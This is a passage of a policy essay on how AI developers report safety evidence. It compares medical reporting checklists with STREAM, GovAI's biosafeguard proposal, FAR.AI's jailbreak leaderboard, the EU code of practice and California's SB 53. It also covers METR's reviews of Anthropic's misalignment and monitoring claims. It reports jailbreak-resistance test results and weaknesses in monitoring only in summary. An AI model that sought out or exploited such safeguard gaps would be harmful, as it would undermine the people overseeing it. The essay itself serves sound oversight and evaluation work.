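Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger association. Among 950 devices, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for those with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware. Both teams drew on the FDA's list of cleared devices, so the two results largely concern the same products and do not independently confirm each other.

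Even a firm association would be stronger evidence for clinical testing than for complete reporting, because a manufacturer that states plainly that it did no study has fully reported this point. The 218 devices with such a statement had almost the same recall rate as the 180 whose documents left it unclear whether a study was done. There were few recalls, but the comparison provides no evidence that a clear statement by itself made a device safer.

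Recalls are also a crude measure of patient harm, but better measures, such as deaths or complications, are rarely available. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials linked to every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three had a main outcome that directly concerned patients' health or daily lives. The search could have missed trials that the FDA's pages did not link to, so three is a minimum. A researcher comparing patient outcomes between well-reported and badly reported devices would still have very few to work with.

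A better public summary is also unlikely to change the FDA's decision on the device it describes, since the agency can consult the full submission. It would mainly affect which devices hospitals buy and how they use them. Researchers could test whether disclosure changes decisions like these without waiting for patients to be harmed. For example, they could randomly give the chat service's business customers either its current model report or one that lists which safeguards run on each interface, then ask them where they would add their own filters. If customers with the fuller report more often chose to add filters to the interfaces that lacked an output classifier, that would be direct evidence that disclosure improves decisions.

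### Box-ticking and stated absences

The PLOS ONE trial supports critics' worry that authors will tick a checklist's boxes without improving the report. In the checklist group, 301 manuscripts had a completed form, but none of them fully reported the animals' characteristics and health before the experiment. Reviewers' strict scoring may explain some of this, since an author could give an animal's weight, consider the item done and still fail it. But a journal that counted completed forms would have recorded about 90% compliance, while the median manuscript satisfied about 40% of the relevant subitems.

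Even a reluctant author can give useful information by stating that something was not done. A hospital that reads one of the 218 explicit statements in Windecker and colleagues' sample knows to test the device locally or choose another. For the 180 devices with no statement, it must first ask the manufacturer, which may not answer. Explicit statements also let readers count how many products lack a study, which puts pressure on the whole industry.

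This reply works only if the statement is specific. A school in Madrid would learn of a gap in the chat service's evidence from "We did not test the output classifier on replies in Spanish." "Language testing: not applicable" would satisfy a careless checker, but the school would learn nothing from it. A form should therefore require the developer to give a result, admit that there was no test, or explain why the item does not apply.

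The statement also has to be true. A page reference helps because anyone with the document can check it, and a false reference is harder to excuse than an omission. PLOS ONE asked for page references but had nobody check them, so authors risked little by filling in the form carelessly. A company that publishes its own completed checklist would also risk little by being careless, unless someone outside the company compared the checklist with the model report.

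## Reporting standards for AI developers and what their reports omit

Since August 2025, outsiders have had a checklist for assessing how companies report tests of whether an AI model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria and cites CONSORT as a precedent. Other groups have proposed standards for safeguards, and lawmakers in Europe and California have made some reporting compulsory. Most of these rules concern a model, so a developer can follow them closely and still disclose little about the classifiers and monitors around it.

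### How STREAM works

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It is based on a checklist that one team member published in 2024. The three lead authors separately expanded that checklist, drawing on shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two model reports with a near-final version, and the team reworded criteria in response. Unlike the CONSORT-AI panel, the outside experts did not vote on each item, so the final choice of criteria rests more on the team's own judgment.

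| Group of criteria | Number | Example of what the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Who wrote the answer key and how anyone checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with a margin of error |
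| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same questions |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, for example by rewording prompts, giving it tools or letting it try several times. A model that scores badly after little elicitation may still be dangerous when used by someone more persistent.

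For each criterion, a report scores one point if it meets both a minimum requirement and a further one, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. When a model grades the answers, for instance, the minimum is to state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. The further requirement is to give a measure of agreement or, if there was no comparison, to explain why. CONSORT-AI's item on error analysis similarly accepts an explanation in place of the analysis.

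McCaslin and colleagues tried to make box-ticking harder by asking specific questions, such as whether a report gives the question-writers' experience in the field, instead of vague ones, such as whether it describes how the test was developed. The information also has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives the scores of human experts but the company's report leaves them out, the company gets no credit for them. This is stricter than CHAI's or TRIPOD-LLM's approach of citing other documents, and it means readers don't have to assemble the evidence themselves.

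McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every STREAM criterion, and they award half points only to recognise partial efforts. They also say that a perfect score is not evidence of safety, because STREAM, like CONSORT, measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full marks for reporting a badly designed test and a mistaken conclusion. The first version of STREAM does not cover red-team tests or studies of how much a model helps human participants, which need details of their own.

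Two of the elicitation criteria are directly relevant to composite systems. Under the first, the developer identifies the model versions it tested and states whether any of them was identical to the released version and had the full set of safeguards. Under the second, it lists the safeguards that were active in each test and states whether testers tried to get past them. For full credit, it also describes how hard they tried or why they didn't, and if refusals affected the results, it should disclose by how much. This matters because a model that refuses half the questions can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answers.

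The developer of the invented chat service could satisfy both criteria by testing only its main model and stating that both classifiers were off. If it included the classifiers in a test, it would not have to report their versions, thresholds or order. Even the example that McCaslin and colleagues offer as exemplary describes a filter for dangerous keywords without specifying which version was running.

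### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM, which they helped create, to score reports that companies had published before it existed. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed then available. The results therefore describe the industry's more detailed reporting in spring 2025.

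| Model report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies left out different things, so a company could have improved its report considerably by adopting its competitors' practices. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the research organisation SecureBio about problems in virology experiments. Google gave confidence intervals for its results but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues took the best score on each criterion from any test in any report, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied,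 eight of them fully. (The total is 23 instead of 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.)

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave an example question from a benchmark, a full account of its elicitation methods, or the combination of results that would have changed its conclusion about risk. Secrecy may explain some of these gaps, but an example question can be useful even with the name of a pathogen blacked out, and OpenAI had published redacted examples in 2024. Security is a weaker reason for leaving out the combination of results. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain, even roughly, how the results combined, so readers couldn't tell whether one more alarming result would have changed its decision.

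OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published this advice when OpenAI reported its results, and OpenAI did disclose the answer format. But a warning that the easier format might hide differences between strong models would have helped readers.

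Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Google's six results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Google's chart, which compared successive Gemini models, did not show this. The comparison with experts is imperfect because their virology scores come from a harder version of the test than Gemini's.

The three scorers had helped write STREAM, which gives them a stake in its usefulness. They reduced the risk of error by having two people score most of the tests separately, settling disagreements as a group, and sending the results to the companies for comment, though only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The scorers also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for later model reports, which would test that impression,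 and there seems to be no second version of the standard.

A newer study of AI testing in general, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had reported comparable results, the developers' records contained 0% of these settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties. Some settings may have been left out by whoever entered the results in the community database that the study used, so the figures probably overstate what developers failed to publish.

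Reuel and colleagues' finding on independent checks is less sensitive to that problem. They found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers of a company's report usually have no second result to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Some outside evaluators already try to test something closer to the released product. SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard, which it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one customers will use, with tools and safeguards in place, and also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. Government institutes have moved more slowly. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators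 share?* presents advice from an international group of these institutes, including to specify the configuration of the model or system under test. According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the institutes were still discussing in February how to extend testing from models to systems.

### GovAI's proposal for biological safeguards

STREAM concerns what a model can do. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where two of STREAM's creators work, has published a proposal on the safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations under four principles.

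| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Companies' results should be comparable | Report performance on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk and with false-positive rates; report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do when they succeed |
| Results should reflect how people reach the model | Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration |
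| Safeguards should change as models and attacks change | Specify how requirements tighten as a model gives more biological help; report how the developer reassesses safeguards after new findings |
| Legitimate research should continue | Give vetted researchers special access; add other oversight where their restrictions are looser |

Buyers of safeguards already face the problem that the same detector can score very differently on different sets of prompts. If every developer reported results on a shared benchmark, buyers could at least compare products. But developers would soon know the benchmark well and could tune their classifiers to it, so its maintainers would need to replace the prompts regularly and keep some private.

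A breakdown by risk category can reveal weaknesses that an overall miss rate hides. Suppose a benchmark contains 900 requests about viruses and 100 about toxins, and a classifier misses nine of the first group and 30 of the second. Its overall miss rate is 3.9%, but it misses 30% of requests about toxins, and an attacker needs only one weak category. False-positive rates matter because a classifier could score perfectly on harmful requests by blocking every question about biology.

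The recommendation on deployment configurations is the most important for composite systems, because the same model can be part of several systems. For example, the chat service's rate of ten harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests holds only for the public website. If the developer published that rate under the model's name, it would be wrong by a factor of four for a business customer without the output classifier and by a factor of 20 for an exempted laboratory.

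GovAI acknowledges that current tests concentrate on safeguards around the model and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all of them into a single "safeguard level" for each deployment. A single level would be easy for customers and regulators to use, but it could mislead them, depending on how the results are combined. An average, for example, would let a developer offset an easily evaded classifier with a strict identity check, which is reasonable if every user has to pass the check but misleading if some users can avoid it.

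### FAR.AI's minimal standard

A developer can report everything GovAI recommends and still have weak safeguards, so FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines this minimum as reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that no known or easily discoverable jailbreak from a set of common types can reliably defeat. The standard covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with defences that several companies already use and have publicly described.

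In July 2026, the team tested one flagship model from each of four companies with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded with more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the other two models, one had 63 in the random test and 385 in the expert test, and the other had 18 and 231. Someone with modest skill would therefore quickly find working jailbreaks for those two. The estimated cost of finding one was more than 100 times higher for the most resistant model than for the least resistant.

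Failure on this test is much more informative than success. A model that fails has a weakness that an outsider found with little effort using familiar methods. A model with no failures in 1,000 random attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.4%. Timm and colleagues estimate that there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so if the random sample was representative, hundreds of thousands of them could work. The test also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses. A method that succeeds with 70% of requests would not count as universal, although it would satisfy most attackers. Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

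The standard's definition sets no limit on false positives, so a developer could meet it with classifiers that block a large share of legitimate chemistry and biology requests. It would work better alongside GovAI's proposal, which covers false positives but sets no minimum performance. Even together, they would leave gaps. If the chat service passed FAR.AI's test, readers would know the assembled product had resisted common attacks, but not which component had stopped them or whether a business customer's version would do as well.

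### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and that the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. The duties are mandatory, but companies can show that they comply either by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable means.

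The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is relevant only to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems". The same paragraph says that a provider's assessment of its model should still include the surrounding system and software where the provider can reasonably foresee them, since these affect how well safeguards work.

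Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI oversight, a model report that contains:

- the model's versions, with differences in their safeguards and risks
- the system prompt
- a justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
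- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test
- a description of every safety measure and its limitations

The randomly selected samples are more useful than the single example under STREAM because a company cannot pick flattering ones. The last field of the inventory for composite systems lists the changes that void earlier results, and its closest existing equivalent is the list of conditions that would undermine the justification.

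The code also fills the largest gap in the medical guidelines, none of which covers the order of the components. Signatories keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, including how software components "build or feed into each other", as far as they know. They have to supply it only if the AI Office requests it. The public may get much less, because signatories publish a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The code does not give a hospital or school that buys access to the model the right to read the full report.

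The code deals with errors mainly after something has gone wrong. If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company sends a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. It must later provide an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This analysis resembles the chat service's ledger of failures, but the incident rules would not require one for the ten replies in that ledger, because they came from a test and harmed nobody.

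When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier justification, it must update the report before releasing the change. Other grounds for an update include new tools, a serious incident and a significant change in how the model fits into AI systems. Replacing an output classifier with a weaker one could therefore trigger an update even if the model stayed the same. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of changes, which would let an AI Office official match a test result to the right configuration.

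### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires certain developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, disclose more about how they define and assess those risks, and report certain safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

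The law also ties its transparency report to the model. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish the report when it deploys a new frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power) or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, this applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and the report includes basic facts such as the release date. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model.

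A company that replaced only its output classifier could reasonably argue that it owed no new report because its frontier model had not changed. A large developer that materially changes its risk framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. But the framework describes the company's general approach, and a new classifier in one product would not necessarily change it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the law as taking "a very light-touch approach", which is accurate for composite systems.

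Neither instrument deals well with a developer that builds a product on somebody else's model. If the chat service's main model was capable enough, its supplier would have to report to the AI Office and publish a transparency report in California. The service's developer would probably not have to produce either document, although it alone knows the classifiers' thresholds, which laboratories are exempt and how often the output classifier times out. Under the code's separate chapter on transparency (European Commission, 2025), suppliers provide relevant information to companies that intend to build on their models. This helps the developer understand its supplier's model, but it doesn't give customers any information about the finished service.

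### What the standards cover

The table compares the five instruments. The FAR.AI standard is the only one that sets a level of performance instead of listing what to report.

| Instrument | Components | Data | Errors | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Exact model version; safeguards active in each test | Number and type of test questions; one example; origin of the answer key | Margins of error and agreement between graders, but no analysis of failures | Whether the tested version matches the released one |
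| GovAI proposal | Safeguards in each major configuration | Shared benchmarks, split by biological risk | False-positive rates; how easily people can bypass safeguards | Whether safeguards are adequate in each configuration |
| FAR.AI standard | No inventory | A common set of jailbreak types | Jailbreaks that work reliably | Resistance to common attacks |
| EU code | Model versions and safety measures; links between software components on request | Outline of training data; random samples from each test | Root causes of serious incidents | Why the model's risks are acceptable, with and without safeguards |
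| SB 53 | The frontier model | No specific requirement | Certain safety incidents | Summary of catastrophic risks from the model, for large developers |

None of the five instruments requires a developer to publish how many harmful requests each component received, stopped and passed on. GovAI comes closest to covering the whole product but is voluntary and limited to biology. The EU code covers the most information about the system, but most of that information may never become public.

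### A recent system card against the table

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent report to compare with these standards. Its section on cyber safeguards is outside the fields that STREAM and GovAI cover, but the same principles apply.

The card distinguishes well between the model and the product. Anthropic states that it ran its cyber capability tests with the safeguards off, the kind of disclosure STREAM requires for chemical and biological tests. The results also indicate what an attacker could get from Fable after bypassing its safeguards. GovAI recommends reporting both this and how easy the safeguards are to bypass, and Anthropic does so.

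The card is weaker on deployment configurations. To follow GovAI's recommendation, Anthropic would need to report the safeguards for each interface and each group of vetted customers, but the card leaves these partly unclear.

The card also omits the versions of the cyber safeguards, which makes outside tests harder to use. FAR.AI's July result came from the previous release, Claude Fable 5. It could be good evidence about Fable 5.1 if the safeguards had stayed the same, but a customer cannot check that without version numbers.

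## Evidence that cannot be published and who checks it

A developer can safely publish a version number, but a full account of a safety test includes material that someone could use to cause harm. Medical researchers withhold patient records to protect privacy and can usually describe everything else. AI developers have more reasons for secrecy, and each justifies withholding different information.

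### Reasons for withholding evidence

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to withhold evidence, but it justifies withholding only dangerous prompts and replies, not counts, as with the chat service's record of failures. Details that help attackers evade the safeguards, such as thresholds, usually need to stay secret only until the developer changes the setting or fixes the weakness.

Commercial secrecy mainly protects the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercial secrets. A company can show such information to reviewers who promise confidentiality, because the risk comes from competitors. Failure rates are different because customers need them to choose a product, even though a bad one may reduce the company's sales.

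Test questions can also lose their value once they are public, because later models may train on them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada therefore advises evaluators not to release benchmarks in full. This applies even to harmless questions, though evaluators can still describe how they wrote and checked them.

A company's explanation for withholding evidence can mix commercial and safety reasons. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This explanation fits both kinds of reason, because helping rivals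 might hurt Anthropic's business or make competition between AI companies more dangerous.

Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's team, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because private exchange is legally and socially difficult. Those documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy the work. A developer could reduce this conflict between secrecy and safety by publishing how well its monitors perform while withholding what makes its training faster.

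### A proposal for three levels of disclosure

In May 2026, four researchers at Oxford proposed a way for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to handle evidence that cannot be published. Their paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), argues that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. Researchers who test an image classifier normally release their code and test set, while a company that finds its model gives no dangerous help with weapons may publish only a prose summary.

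The rules would apply to papers arguing that a highly capable model is safe enough or has adequate safeguards. They would also apply to papers reporting any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, whatever the test found.

| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that others can repeat the test | A full empirical conclusion |
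| Controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | Everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a decision to release |

Authors would also complete a claim inventory, stating for each safety claim its scope, the evidence needed to check it, the level of disclosure they want and any remaining uncertainty. The scope includes which version they tested and which other parts of the system were running, such as monitoring, output processing and referral to staff. For example, the chat service's developer would have to state whether the output classifier was on.

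A panel of five to seven people would review controlled evidence and write a public statement of 200 to 500 words. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test of 2,400 prompts about weapons. In their example, the panel finds the claim adequately supported within its scope, but notes that the grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample and that the authors had not allowed for this. Readers would learn about this weakness without seeing the prompts.

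At the restricted level, a claim from a company with thorough evidence that nobody else may see gets no more weight than a claim from a company with no evidence. This rule is harsh on the first company but reasonable, because readers cannot tell the two companies apart.

NeurIPS would introduce the rules over three years, starting with questions on its existing author checklist. In the second year, it would try confidential review on at most five papers, and in the third it would add public labels and sanctions. Authors who justified secrecy poorly would have to revise. If they refused to move a claim to another level, the paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. The conference would reject any paper whose authors had requested confidential review in bad faith.

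### Cost, independence and reach

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that reviewing five papers would take a panel's members 200 to 300 hours combined, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. This is manageable but doesn't allow deep checking. Reading the 2,400 prompts in their example at one minute each would take one person 40 hours. A panel could judge the scoring rules and a sample of the results, but it could not attack the safeguards itself. The estimate excludes secure computers, which the institutions hosting the reviews would provide.

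Each host would be another place from which someone could steal dangerous material. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and others later probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses.

Under the proposal, panel members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had a funding relationship with the authors' organisation in the past two. Because the panel would receive the evidence without the authors' names, the host would have to check members for these conflicts.

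The proposal is also inconsistent about who may serve on the panel. Its main text allows only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. An appendix adds staff of evaluation organisations such as METR, provided that no single developer supplies most of the organisation's funding. Staff of an organisation that got 45% of its income from each of two developers would therefore qualify.

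The largest limitation is that the rules would miss most claims that a particular product is safe, because these usually appear in the company's own model report, which nobody submits to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to accept the rules because peer review gives the companies' work legitimacy. That may hold for research papers, but even there the first year would depend on reviewers checking the inventories properly, and the PLOS ONE trial found almost no benefit from a checklist that nobody compared with the manuscript. The three levels are more useful as a template for companies and their evaluators than as a conference rule.

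### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic already gives outsiders confidential evidence about its risk reports, which assess the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The section's argument rests on eight claims about hidden capabilities, known and unknown misalignment, and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

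In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR states that none of the review's conclusions changed after Anthropic commented on the draft.

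Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore does not extend to a more capable model, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place.

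The reviewers saw examples that were left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their conclusion, because they had based it on the models' limited capabilities. For a product whose safety depends on its monitor, the same discovery could overturn the safety claim.

Outside reviewers can also find plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

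In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on the same subject, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may be accurate, but it omits doubts that readers needed in order to interpret it.

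A short note on redactions can tell readers how far to rely on the public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. METR's November assessment of Anthropic instead lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know that they have to take much of the assessment on trust.

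METR's trustworthiness is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's critical findings are evidence of its independence, but only weak evidence for the period when Anthropic held a veto, because Anthropic could have blocked a review without the public hearing of it.

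The terms have since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether any findings depend on the removed material. This addresses the problem of hidden vetoes, but Anthropic still decides whether METR keeps its access.

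### What official bodies ask evaluators to share

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to share as much as they safely can and to adjust the detail to the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the system. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need full details of any weakness to fix it.

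If evaluators cannot publish a dangerous dataset, the department wants them to explain how they created and validated it, perhaps with synthetic examples. They should also disclose any relationship with the developer. These rules are sensible, but hospitals and schools that buy an AI product do not clearly belong to any of the three audiences. They need to know which safeguards protect their own interface. That is more than the public needs, but much less than a full list of weaknesses.

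In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published a more technical guide for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* covers automated tests of what models can do. Under the guide, evaluators should record the model's version and provider, the settings, whether safeguards were on and why, and any attempts to bypass them. They should also keep complete logs from the tested model and any model that graded it. The provider matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company runs it.

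The network's guide excludes tests of safeguards and most problems specific to testing agents, so it offers little help with testing a composite system as a whole. It also has no section on withholding evidence, so an evaluator who follows it will have a record of every successful jailbreak but will need the Canadian advice to decide who may read that record.

### What the law lets companies redact

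Under the EU's code of practice, a company gives the AI Office its model report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. If the company publishes a summary, it can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the two versions later. But neither the code nor the California law requires the developer to tell the public who has examined a redacted item and what they concluded.

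### Who can enforce disclosure

| Enforcer | What it can examine | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal editors | Manuscript and checklist | Refuse to publish | Often do not check the checklist |
| FDA | The manufacturer's full submission | Keep a device off the market | Much of the evidence stays private |
| EU AI Office | Full model report, and more on request | Fine the company or restrict the model | Duties concern the model more than the product |
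| California's attorney general | Published documents, and retained originals in an investigation | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers | The penalty is small for such companies |
| Business customers | Public report and whatever the contract provides | Buy elsewhere | Small customers have little bargaining power |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Publish criticism | Cannot stop a release |
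| Courts | Internal documents relevant to a lawsuit | Award damages or order changes | Usually act after something has gone wrong |

The main difference from medicine is timing. Most medical AI devices need FDA clearance before they go on sale, so the agency can demand missing evidence while the manufacturer still has a strong reason to supply it. Neither the EU nor California requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a frontier model. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum fine, the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million, is a much stronger deterrent.

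Contracts may matter more than regulators for a smaller company that builds a product on someone else's model, as the chat service's developer does. A hospital group could refuse to buy the service unless an outside evaluator examined the withheld test results and published a conclusion, so the group would not need to see any dangerous material. Once a large customer had obtained that conclusion, the developer could give it to every school and clinic at almost no extra cost.

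### A public entry for each withheld item

A public report should state that each withheld item exists, why the developer is withholding it, who has seen it and what they concluded. The table gives invented entries for the chat service's June release.

| Withheld item | Reason | Who has seen it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 harmful test conversations | Misuse | Two chemists at an outside evaluator, who read 200 | They match the published description, but there are too few in Mandarin |
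| Thresholds for both classifiers, published as "setting C" | Evasion | The same evaluator | The tested and live thresholds were identical on 20 June |
| Details of four failures with a common cause, published as "language" | Evasion, until the developer retrains the classifiers | The same evaluator | The stated cause is plausible, but nobody has tested the repair |
| Training data for the main model | The supplier's commercial secrecy | Nobody outside the supplier | None |

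Some entries will have to be vague. METR found that certain redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Even a broad label such as "language" is better than no entry, because customers can ask about it and reviewers can later check whether the developer published the details as promised.

The developer should name the evaluator and state how long the review took, who paid for it and whether the developer could veto the findings. The evaluator should write the conclusion in its own words, including whether the withheld material made it more or less confident in the safety claim. Without that last detail, customers would not have learned that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to people who had seen more of the evidence.

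A safety claim should not depend on evidence that nobody outside the organization that holds it has seen. The chat service's developer can report that its supplier will not disclose the main model's training data, but it cannot then claim that the older public prompts in its tests were new to the model.
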